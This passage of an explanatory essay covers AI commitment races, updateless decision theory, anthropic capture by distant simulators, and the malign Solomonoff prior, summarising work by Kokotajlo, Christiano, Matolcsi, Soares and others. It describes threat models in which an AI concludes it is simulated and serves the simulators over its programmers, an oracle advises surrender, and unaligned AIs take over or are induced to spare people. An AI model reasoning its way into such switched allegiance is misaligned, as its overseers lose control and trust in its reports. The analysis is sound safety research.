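Agents can also clash without trying to take advantage of each other. In an example of Kokotajlo's, two AIs each think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

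The difference between the two standards can be small. Suppose A values its share in proportion to the number of units, while B values its share in proportion to the square root of that number. Of 100 units, the Nash solution gives A 66.7 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 61.8. If A insists on the Nash solution and B insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to about 105 units, and they go to war over the extra 5.

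### Committing before thinking

An agent that thinks for longer could better predict what others will do, and might notice that there are several standards of fairness. But thinking about B can also weaken A's position, because it is a rough way of observing B. If A concludes that B will probably demand 60 of 100, A's best response is to accept 40, and a B that can predict this reasoning has a reason to demand 60. A would have done better to commit before predicting B's demand. B has the same incentive to commit early, so both may commit while they still know very little.

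Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Becoming updateless is an especially drastic way to commit early, because it amounts to making many commitments at once, all based on what the agent believes at the time. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

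One objection is that damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so they should be rare among AIs too. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to make lasting commitments, whereas an AI might only need to change its code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against. Another objection is that an AI rash enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other bad arguments of the same form and be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it.

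Philosophers noticed a similar problem decades earlier. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) discusses a rule for judging each strategy as if the opponent would see it and make the best reply. In chicken, a driver who follows this rule drives straight on, because an opponent who saw that strategy would swerve. If both drivers follow the rule, they crash head-on and die.

Gibbard thinks the rule rests on a confusion. A player may be sure that his opponent will have expected whatever he chooses, but it doesn't follow that if he chose differently, the opponent would have expected that instead. Similarly, someone who is good at arithmetic can be sure that he will add prizes of $58 and $67 correctly, but he can't make them worth $130 by writing down $130.

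An FDT agent could reply that a predictor who runs the agent's own procedure is not like a sum, because her prediction would change if the procedure's output did. This is a good reply when the predictor only responds to the agent, but it fails when each driver tries to be the one the other responds to.

Two agents cannot always predict each other, even if each can read the other's code. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. If each could predict the other before jumping, one would make sure their feet matched and the other would make sure they didn't. Both can't succeed, so at least one robot must jump without knowing what the other will do.

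### What never updating costs

Counterfactual mugging shows why an agent might not want to act on everything it knows. The updateless agent pays $100 after the coin lands heads, because a policy of paying would have earned it $10,000 on tails. The same choice can depend on a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that doesn't know the digit has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying. If it works out the digit before deciding, it will refuse whenever the digit means it has to pay, and a predictor who foresees this will never reward it.

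But the digit might be useful for something else. An agent can't tell in advance which facts it would do better to act on and which it would do better to ignore. The same trade-off applies to facts about other agents. If A adjusts its behavior to B's demand, A can avoid a clash, but B can exploit this.

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, shows how much an agent that never updates might have to pay. Suppose the predictor comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed tails, she would have brought the agent $10,000 every week. By the agent's original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the last, so it never stops paying. After two years, it has given up $10,400 for the sake of a world it knows isn't real.

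The policy also depends on everything else in the prior. Demski imagines an agent that initially thinks it has a 50% chance of living among lizards who richly reward anyone with a policy of updating. It actually lives on Earth, which has no such lizards. But if the lizards' rewards would be large enough, it will refuse every counterfactual mugging, however profitable, to qualify for them. Real agents need broad priors to learn what world they are in, and such priors contain many possibilities like this one.

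### Does being updateless end the race?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that, contrary to what some people expect, superintelligent agents are unlikely to avoid commitment races simply by being updateless. In the division of 100, an updateless agent must decide whether its demand should depend on B's. If B will probably give way according to the agent's prior, it chooses a demand that doesn't depend on B's. A B with a similar prior does the same, which puts them back in the game where neither can look, and that ends badly if both are too optimistic. Following FDT doesn't help, because an FDT agent also starts from a prior, which may favor committing at once.

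If an agent learns everything before deciding which facts to act on, others can still exploit it by influencing those facts, unless its procedure for deciding doesn't depend on them. In that case, the agent is being updateless again.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then act as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the problem is choosing which information should affect the agent's actions. No rule settles this for every prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

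One reader suggested a compromise: agents would always act on what they work out by reasoning and be updateless only about what they observe. They would then never have a motive to stop thinking. But an agent that does this may lose to others that don't, so it would have to be fairly sure that the others had all adopted the same rule. Soto thought it possible but not very likely that they would, partly because agents might commit before they had thought enough to agree.

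Yudkowsky is optimistic for a more general reason. He invented a predecessor of FDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He is equally sceptical that, when two such agents divide $10, the one that commits first should get $9. He thinks it would be especially strange if that were the agent that had thought less. He expects capable agents to find a way of bargaining that gives nobody a reason to race to commit first.

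Intelligent agents tend to converge on whatever works best for problems that each of them faces alone. In bargaining, however, what works best depends on the other agents. A policy that does well against agents who give way can be disastrous against those who don't. Greater intelligence may not help much, since the other side may be just as intelligent. A superintelligent system would easily beat a human at Go, but its intelligence wouldn't make it any easier to beat a copy of itself.

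Two agents that accept the same decision theory can also bargain differently, because they model the situation differently or notice different evidence. And an AI might face an important negotiation long before it was close to perfectly rational. Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably cope, but wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be that rational. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, having made little progress on the problem since 2009.

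### Changing a commitment after learning more

Agents that commit early would benefit from being able to correct their mistakes later. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way to do this for agents that have overlooked a possibility altogether. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of it. It then switches to the policy that is best under that prior, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan.

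An example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who makes the best response to her policy. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves and the predictor drives straight, and nothing if the predictor swerves. She plans never to swerve, expecting the predictor to foresee this and give way. Then she sees the predictor drive straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and drive straight whatever she does.

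Let p be the probability that Alice should have assigned at the start to meeting a crazy predictor. Never swerving loses 10p on average, while swerving whenever the predictor doesn't swerve loses 1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 1/10. A closed-minded Alice never swerves, so she crashes into every crazy predictor she meets.

However, an ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. He will drive straight on if he knows that seeing this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy according to its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy. If p is 20%, for instance, the open-minded Alice always loses 1, even to ordinary predictors, but the closed-minded Alice loses 2 on average.

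Demski adds that agents often don't know which prior they would endorse. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use humanity's prior, and have narrowed this down to two candidates. If the AI always acted on an even mixture of the two, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of the correct prior. The designers would want it to find out which was correct and change its policy. One objection is that any agent that updates has an incentive to modify itself to stop. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents wouldn't want to modify themselves too, and that one with a foolish prior might well do so out of ignorance.

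Open-mindedness protects agents from commitments they made because they overlooked something. It might have helped Kokotajlo's two AIs if neither had heard of the other's standard of fairness. It doesn't help two agents that have considered every relevant possibility and still disagree about how likely the other is to give way.

### Commitments that can come back

In ordinary negotiations, people can usually back down if they accept some penalty. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who commit themselves by attaching a penalty to conceding, and finds that those who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study groups whose members announce the smallest share they will accept before each round. Each announcement becomes binding only with some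 probability. When everyone has to agree, the result can be wasteful delay. Delay is much milder than war, but these bargainers get another chance to agree.

A proposal called Boomerang would also give AIs a chance to reconsider their commitments. Agents would register them with a shared institution, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. Each commitment would take effect only after a fixed period, during which the agent could withdraw it.

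Suppose the period is one minute, and Alice and Bob are playing chicken. At one second past the hour, Alice commits to driving straight. A second later Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same. Before the minute is up, each must submit a final decision on whether to withdraw, scrambled so that nobody can read it yet and neither can change it later. Only the agent that committed later may make this decision depend on the other's, so Bob can decide to withdraw if Alice doesn't. If she keeps her commitment, he swerves and they both live. In the division of 100, the slower agent would get 40 instead of nothing.

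The rules also have to stop Alice and Bob from making their decisions credible early, since that would start a new race. To prevent this, the rules let anyone who learns an agent's final decision before the deadline cancel that agent's commitment. An agent might get around this by announcing its decision in public and paying a trusted third party to scramble and submit it. Bob might also refuse to withdraw, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest part would be persuading everyone to use the same institution and make no commitments elsewhere.

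This last problem seems to rule out Boomerang for distant agents that can only predict each other. They can't register anything with a common institution, and they have no shared clock to show who committed first. Boomerang could still reduce the danger among AIs on Earth.

Delaying commitments can also cause agents to miss out on deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two agents everything, and each would much rather have a guaranteed half. Before the toss, both will agree to share, but once the coin has landed, the winner has no reason to.

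### Resisting just enough

An agent could also remove the reward for bullying. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and the first demands $6 when the second thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky proposes that the second agent accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done at least as well by asking for $5. In general, the agent accepts an unfair demand with a probability just below the fair share divided by the demand.

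Partial resistance of this kind sacrifices much less than always refusing. In the division of 100, an agent facing a committed demand for 60 expects about 33 if it accepts five times out of six, 40 if it always accepts, and nothing if it always refuses. Suppose that every bargaining partner would demand 60 from an agent that always accepts. Some are stubborn and would demand 60 from anyone, while the rest would settle for 50 if they knew they wouldn't gain by demanding more. Partial resistance is then better than always accepting if fewer than 60% of partners are stubborn, whereas always refusing is better than always accepting only if fewer than 20% are.

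It also makes honest disagreements about fairness less dangerous. If A demands 66.7 and B thinks A should have 61.8, B accepts about 93% of the time, so they fail to reach a deal in about 7% of cases instead of every time.

This works only if other agents adjust to the policy, and they may have reasons not to. An opponent could also set its own standard of fairness and punish B in proportion to how far B's standard differs from it. B would then do best by adopting the opponent's standard. Each side is trying to get the other to adjust, and neither can assume it will succeed. A bully that expects most agents to give in may keep demanding 60 and accept that a few deals will fail.

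### Could superintelligent agents solve it easily?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argues that agents don't have to hurry. On this view, an agent can take its time deciding what to demand, provided it commits before simulating anyone else and doesn't think for so long that simulating it becomes impractical for others. Superintelligent agents could therefore study bargaining carefully, predict roughly what others would consider fair, and make nearly compatible demands.

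The post also proposes a rule for demands that overlap slightly. Suppose A and B each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They each end up with 47%, so a small mistake leads to a small loss. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a timid agent, and still get 49% if it didn't meet one.

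Making clashes less destructive has a drawback, though. Under the same rule, two agents that both demand 60% would end up with 20% each instead of nothing. In the division of 100, it would then be worth committing as long as the other agent's chance of committing was below a third, rather than a fifth. At the new equilibrium, the agents would clash 11% of the time instead of 4%, and each would expect 46.7 instead of 48. The rule prevents disasters, but it also makes agents more willing to risk a clash. (Safe Pareto improvements, another way to soften conflict, aim to leave every party at least as well off.)

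The strongest challenge to the post was an imaginary opponent, a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. Like a blackmailer who threatens everyone, a rock doesn't respond to refusals. An agent that could make itself like a rock would therefore win, and the race would resume. The post answers that real rocks have no power, and that powerful agents that behave like rocks were designed by something intelligent, which would have foreseen a refusal.

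Within a day, the author became less confident, because an agent might accidentally imagine another accurately before committing. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception for rocks that had become rocks before they could know about the exception. Giving way to these rocks would avoid a damaging conflict, and the exception couldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because the rocks it covered hadn't known about it. But if many agents reason like this, those that commit earliest, when they know least, still win.

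A commenter replied that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If most rocks turn out to be former bullies in disguise, other agents will learn to suspect and refuse them all, which makes the disguise useless. The author found this plausible, but only if refusals can somehow influence agents too simple to simulate those who refuse them. That influence would have to come from a simpler pattern of reasoning that both kinds of agent share. Whether distant agents share enough of this reasoning to make early commitments unprofitable is as uncertain as the correlations that acausal trade depends on.

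## Can distant simulators change what an agent believes?

Distant agents might change what an agent believes about itself, in addition to using commitments to change what it expects others to do. If they run enough simulations of an agent, it may conclude that it is probably in one of them and try to please whoever controls the simulation. Bostrom called this anthropic capture. The simulators don't have to contact the agent if it can work out that somebody would have a reason to simulate it.

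### From deterrence to attack

The idea began in 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that people could deter a rogue AI, even one they had no power over, by making it doubt that its world was real. He developed this in a series of blog posts that year, ending with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

One post describes a puzzle in which Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build an AI that seizes the world to protect its supply of rewards. Nobody else can tell which of them is competent, so a coin toss decides who builds the AI. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate the one Bob would have built and show it everything it would have seen if he had won. Alice's AI will keep rewarding the simulated AI if it leaves people reasonably free, and will stop otherwise.

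If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is in the real world or the simulation. Nelson gives an unrestricted takeover a value of 1 and a takeover that leaves people free a value of 0.999. Let s be the AI's probability that it is in the simulation. An unrestricted takeover is worth 1 − s, because it earns nothing in the simulation, while leaving people free is worth 0.999 either way. The AI should therefore leave people free if s is above 0.001. Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept such an argument, but thought that an AI might. He considered success unlikely but thought the plan was worth trying.

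Bostrom included the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one way to control a powerful AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it with more familiar methods, such as isolating the AI from the outside world or limiting its information.

But if people could do this to a hostile AI, a distant superintelligence could do it to a helpful one. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, called this "probable environment hacking" and credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with recognising it as a security problem. Yudkowsky's article, which appeared on the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives three conditions under which he would expect the attack to succeed by default:

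- The AI reasons about what causes its sense data, and considers simulations as a possible cause.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably follow a decision theory like FDT and care what happens in its part of the universe.
- Its goals are set up so that changing its beliefs about its environment can change what it tries to do.

The last condition could easily hold for an AI that tries to do what its programmers want. Suppose it takes its programmers to be whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. The attack would then go as follows:

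1. The AI realises that a distant superintelligence could gain control of the AI's region by simulating millions of copies of it.
2. It predicts that the superintelligence will do this, because simulating a young AI costs very little compared with what the region is worth.
3. It can't distinguish itself from the copies, so it concludes that it is probably one of them.
4. It decides that the superintelligence is probably causing the keystrokes, and starts to serve the superintelligence instead of its programmers.

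The real AI causes the damage by acting on its own predictions, without any contact from the superintelligence. The superintelligence would save resources by not running the simulations if the AI expected them anyway. But if the superintelligence follows a theory like functional decision theory (FDT), it may treat its choice about running the simulations as correlated with the AI's prediction of that choice, and so have a reason to run them.

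### How copies change an agent's beliefs

The third step relies on a principle from philosophy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, a villain on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. Philosophers who never lie send him a message saying that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, with exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, they will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think there is a 50% chance he is the duplicate.

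In his argument, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate a sleeper called Al however it lands. When Al wakes, he should think there is a 10% chance that the coin landed heads. Finding out who he is shouldn't change this, because the coin didn't affect the duplication.

Now suppose someone tells him that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he should still think there is a 10% chance of heads. He compares this with a case where the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing new about the coin. If x is Al's probability that he is Al, it follows that

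0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)) = 0.1

which is true only if x is one half.

An opponent could reply that someone who wakes up remembering Al's childhood should trust those memories and conclude that he is Al and the coin landed heads. Elga rejects this because the duplicate would have the same memories. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects to the whole approach. He thinks principles of this kind usually confuse uncertainty with risk, and that Elga's principle leads to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

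If Elga is right, an agent that knows there are 1,000 simulated copies of it and one real version should be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, confident that it is in a simulation. But his principle applies only to individuals in the same possible world, so an agent can't use it to work out how likely it is that the copies exist.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that distant simulators are running 1,000 copies of it, and that otherwise there are no copies. If it keeps to 1% and divides that equally among itself and the copies, it will think there is about a 1% chance that it is in a simulation. If it instead weights each possible world in proportion to the number of agents like itself, it will put the chance at about 91%. Simulators who want to capture the agent would much prefer that it use the second method, because they could then make up for its doubts by running more copies.

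In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) argues that people are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, but rejects the common idea that discovering or running many simulations must raise the odds. So someone can take the simulation hypothesis very seriously and still doubt that simulators gain influence just by adding copies.

### CDT gives no immunity

A CDT agent can be vulnerable to distant simulators even though it never helps anyone because of what its choice implies about agents it can't affect. Dr. Evil doesn't need an unusual decision theory to surrender, because if he is the duplicate, surrendering causes the philosophers to treat him well.

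Suppose a CDT agent cares only about its own rewards and believes there are 1,000 simulated copies of it. The simulators give a copy 1 unit if it obeys and nothing if it doesn't. The real agent would get 100 units by disobeying and nothing by obeying. Obeying has an expected value of about 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, and disobeying about 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The agent therefore obeys, even though the real one gives up 100 units and gets nothing.

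CDT protects an agent from acausal threats only while the agent is sure that it isn't in the threatener's simulation. Experience may not help the agent work out whether it is real or simulated, because a good simulation shows the copies exactly what the real agent sees until it decides. The agent may find out when the promised reward doesn't arrive, but by then it could have handed over power permanently.

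An updateless agent can also adopt a policy of ignoring threats from simulators, and those who foresee this have no reason to run the simulations. Refusing rewards, however, doesn't make the agent better off. It has a reason to accept them if it values what the simulators offer across all its copies more than what its real self would give up.

### Would an AI learn that it isn't in a simulation?

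Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in the comments on the Arbital article. Christiano distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few mistakes because it thinks it may be in a simulation, and people can limit the damage by correcting each mistake as it occurs. This is still difficult, because all the AI's prediction systems could fail at once and keep failing until someone stepped in.

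In the strong form, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano regarded this as a failure to learn, because an AI that has predicted a hundred times that the simulators would intervene, and been wrong every time, should work out that it isn't in a simulation.

An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation gives odds of about 100,000 to 1. If each wrong prediction halved those odds, it would conclude after only 17 that it was probably real. It would make tens of thousands of mistakes before reaching that conclusion only if it learned almost nothing from each one.

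Yudkowsky doubted that these were mistakes. If capturing the AI required it to predict correctly that distant superintelligences were running millions of copies of it, he expected them to run the copies. Simulating an AI at this early stage would take them very little computing power. The AI's belief that it was probably one of the copies would then be justified, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would not remove it. The simulators could also create copies that remembered a hundred failed predictions, so remembering such failures wouldn't show that the AI was real.

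Christiano answered that giving every copy equal weight is a critical failure of learning, and that calling the resulting beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. He compared this with AIXI, an idealised agent that learns by weighing every computable way of predicting its observations. Some fairly simple predictors predict as if the simulation argument were wrong, and AIXI must predict about as well as they do in the long run, so it can't become almost infinitely confident that it is in a simulation. Christiano thought existing machine-learning methods probably wouldn't either.

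Christiano's standard is more useful for people who rely on an AI, because they need good predictions from the AI in front of them, even if a million copies elsewhere are right. Training that penalises the real AI's errors would therefore favour predictors that ignore simulators. But this protects people only if the AI makes its first mistakes on decisions they can reverse. A well-informed AI could predict ordinary events perfectly for years because it expected simulators to intervene only after a very important decision.

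### An oracle that advises surrender

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines such a decision. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict accurately what people will observe after each possible decision. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, people ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

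By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle notices that short simulations containing only an oracle and its observations would take little compute to run. There could be millions of these for every real decision of this importance, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one.

The oracle then considers why anyone would run these simulations. One plausible reason is to influence real oracles that reason in the same way. The oracle judges that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than humanity's, so the simulators probably want the aliens to win. It expects them to show it a disappointed president if it recommends war and a satisfied one if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to lead to approval and recommends it, and humanity surrenders.

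The oracle isn't lying and doesn't want the aliens to win. If the simulations exist, it may even be right about its own future observations. The simulators could also influence more than one treaty. Matolcsi suggests that, whatever else they want, they would all like humanity to hand power to an AI whose job is to work out what simulators value and provide it.

He identifies two problems with relying on the oracle. One is that people and the oracle can have good reasons to disagree about whether they are in a simulation. In the story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone who only wanted to influence an oracle would simulate his life in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but thinks its simulators have produced only the one sentence it heard from him. The farmer knows he exists, but can't prove it to the oracle.

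Designers could make the oracle assume that people are as real as it is. But humanity may make most of its important decisions before spreading far beyond Earth, and simulating everyone on Earth could still take few resources relative to the value of a chance to influence a whole universe. The oracle might then conclude that it and the people are all in a simulation. Matolcsi thinks the bigger problem is that the designers asked the oracle for a probability instead of asking about expected value.

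The worry about predictors is older than this story. In 2023, Evan Hubinger, Treutlein and several colleagues considered using language models purely to make predictions, and warned that a model might expect a hostile system to be simulating it. It could then predict whatever that system would want it to see. Matolcsi's version applies to any sufficiently capable predictor, though he thinks it probably won't matter in practice for some time, because building a truthful oracle is hard for more ordinary reasons. By February 2026, people were asking the same about AIs that seek rewards, as in a post called *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

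### Weighing the stakes as well as the odds

The decision affects large parts of the universe if the crisis is real, but only what the simulators have set aside for it if the crisis is a simulation that takes little compute. People who care about overall consequences should therefore give the real case more weight than its probability alone justifies.

Suppose there are N simulated copies of each real decision-maker, and the real decision matters S times as much as each simulated one. The real case then carries S/(S + N) of the total weight. With 1,000 copies, an agent that gives every case equal weight is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. But if the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one, the real case carries 1,000,000/1,001,000 of the weight, or about 99.9%, so the agent should act almost as if it were certain that it is real.

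| Simulated copies per real agent | Probability of being in a simulation | Weight of the real case if it matters a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9999999% | 0.1% |

The simulators would need more than a million copies for each real agent to overcome this defence by numbers alone. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks he is probably in a simulation that will end when he finishes writing, and that there is a decent chance a message of thanks will appear in the sky before it ends. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because money would be worthless to him if he won.

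The simulators could also offer larger rewards. If each copy receives r for obeying, and the real agent gives up x, an agent that values both in the same way should obey if N × r is greater than x. Giving 1 unit to each of 1,000 copies is then no more persuasive than giving 1,000 units to one copy. The simulators can influence an oracle that considers only probabilities just by running many copies, but to persuade this agent they must offer more in total than they want it to give up.

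Even this might be easy for simulators in a much bigger universe. Earlier in 2024, Matolcsi thought most of the expected value might come from the chance that such simulators would share a tiny part of their universe. He later argued that the decisions of that universe's real inhabitants would matter still more, so real decisions should dominate overall. But this argument compares all real decision-makers with all simulated ones, so it doesn't show that an agent in a small universe should ignore a large enough reward. An agent with no limit on how much it can value an outcome is also open to Pascal's mugging, with a simulator in place of the mugger.

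All these calculations assume the agent can count copies. In an infinite universe, it needs another measure, such as the length of the shortest description that picks out each copy.

### Simulating an AI so that it spares people

Some people still hope to use anthropic capture on an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Nelson's original plan was to threaten to shut the AI down. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers several versions and argues that none would work.

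In one version, people ask the AI for half of the reachable universe. They promise to use some of it to simulate the AI, and to reward the copies if they also give up half. Suppose the rewards come to 1% of the universe. An AI that cares only about how much of the universe it can use gets all of it by refusing and 51% by agreeing. The rewards come out of the half it gives up, so they can't fully make up for the loss, however many copies people run.

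People could instead try to build an AI that cares only about its own sense data, and promise to punish any copies that refuse. Soares counts this as a threat in the narrow sense and thinks an agent following a theory like FDT would probably ignore it.

He also thinks the AI would recognise the real world when it got there. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build. For example, it might be very hard to fake a global stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades without simulating the traders' brains.

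Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) tries to avoid these objections. In his plan, the simulators are people in worlds where humanity has built an aligned superintelligence and spread across the universe. They simulate civilisations like their own that are about to build advanced AI. If an unaligned AI takes over in one of the simulations, they give it ten planets in the real universe if it binds itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to check whether its world is real. An AI that refuses gets at most a computer to run on.

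An AI that spares Earth gives up one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation run by people who reward it for sparing Earth. If s is its probability of being in such a simulation, sparing Earth is worthwhile when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11, about 9%. The simulators would have much better technology than people have now, so they could make the simulations more convincing. They would also be giving away their own planets, which lets them offer more than they ask for.

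This doesn't answer Soares's question of why the AI should expect simulators to reward mercy. They might reward it for achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with molecule-sized corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that descendants of humanity would have an unusually strong reason to simulate this moment in history, and hopes that a future AI will read his post as evidence of what they would want. But Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) had already raised the possibility that other simulation arguments would completely outweigh the human one, so that nobody could predict what the AI would do.

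The number of planets that aligned civilisations must offer also depends on p, the share of civilisations like humanity that build an aligned AI. Suppose each of those gives unaligned AIs K planets in total. If every unaligned AI spares its creators and leaves them one planet, unaligned AIs give up 1 − p planets per civilisation on average and receive pK. They gain only if K is more than (1 − p)/p, which is 9 planets when p is 10% and 99 when p is 1%. Either number would be a small share of the planets available to a civilisation that controlled many galaxies.

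Soares thinks p may be far smaller. If success would have required 75 lucky coin tosses, K would have to be about 4 × 10²², and he doubts the survivors could save even one star system by giving away everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like humanity, including those that prepared better, not just the ways the present situation might have turned out.

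Sparing people may also require an AI to give up more than one planet. Its fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and a delay would put some galaxies permanently out of its reach. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay would lose about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival aliens, Matolcsi raises this to at most one part in a hundred million, and he thinks humanity could offer the AI more than that in return.

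People who survive might not want to pay, though. In the comments, one reader compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's promise to spend any future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. A second thought an AI unsure whether people would pay might put the chance at 50% and still accept. A third pointed out that an unaligned AI that had won could also run simulations and reward its younger self for taking over. If such AIs usually win, they will have more resources for this than people will. The same reader thought the number of simulations shouldn't matter anyway, only the AI's chance of winning and how much people would pay if it lost.

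Matolcsi agreed that this was true in theory for an AI that maximises expected value, but thought the first AI to take over might reason more like a CDT agent. Running many copies could then affect its behaviour, because it would respond to the probability that it was in a simulation. He conceded that other simulators might later exploit the same weakness, but by then the AI might already have bound itself to leave people alone.

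## Can hostile hypotheses take over a simplicity-based prior?

Matolcsi's oracle recommends surrender because it has considered who might be simulating it. In 2016, Christiano argued that distant agents could also influence a predictor that never considers this. The predictor would only have to try out every possible explanation of its data and give more weight to the shorter ones. Some short explanations contain whole civilisations, whose members could decide what gets predicted. (Matolcsi regards this as a special case of his own, simpler argument.)

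### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It gives a string of 0s and 1s, x, the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that only add unused bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. M(x) is roughly the chance of getting x by tossing a coin to choose each bit of a program and then running it.

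Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by discarding the programs that have already been wrong and comparing the weights of the rest. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and outputs 0 next, and the other is 14 bits long and outputs 1. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the probability of a 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents this method as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates.

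A program's length depends on the programming language, so there are many Solomonoff priors, and nobody has a neutral way to choose between them. No computer can calculate any of them exactly, because that would require determining what every program will eventually output.

### A limit on total error

Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee that if a k-bit program predicts the data well, the predictor's total surprise will exceed the program's by at most k bits, however long it goes on predicting. Surprise here is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability given to what happened. The bound holds because the prior gives the program a weight of 2^(−k), and so gives the data at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the program does.

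But this guarantee limits only the total, so the errors could all fall on the most important decisions. Giving a one-in-a-million chance to something that then happens adds about 20 bits of surprise, so if k is 1,000, the guarantee leaves room for 50 such errors. It also doesn't cover predictions that nobody can check. If people ask what would happen under each of two plans and then carry out one, they never learn whether the forecast for the other was right.

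### How a simple universe could gain influence

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops Christiano's argument, starting with an imaginary programming language that works like Python, except that programmers must type each letter of a command ten times. Python has a command that runs any text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is therefore to type that command the long way and put ordinary Python after it. If the new language had security features that Python lacked, these short programs would bypass them.

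Something similar could happen when a predictor looks for the shortest program that forecasts what a person will type. The program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, and the universe may have had a simpler beginning than the Earth, so simulating the whole universe could take fewer bits than simulating the Earth alone. The program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate this one. If that universe has simpler laws, this program might be the shortest.

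Its inhabitants could then gain influence as follows:

1. The program runs a simple universe for an enormous time, and intelligent life evolves and spreads through it.
2. The inhabitants work out their own laws of physics, notice how simple they are, and realise that programs containing them have a lot of weight in the prior.
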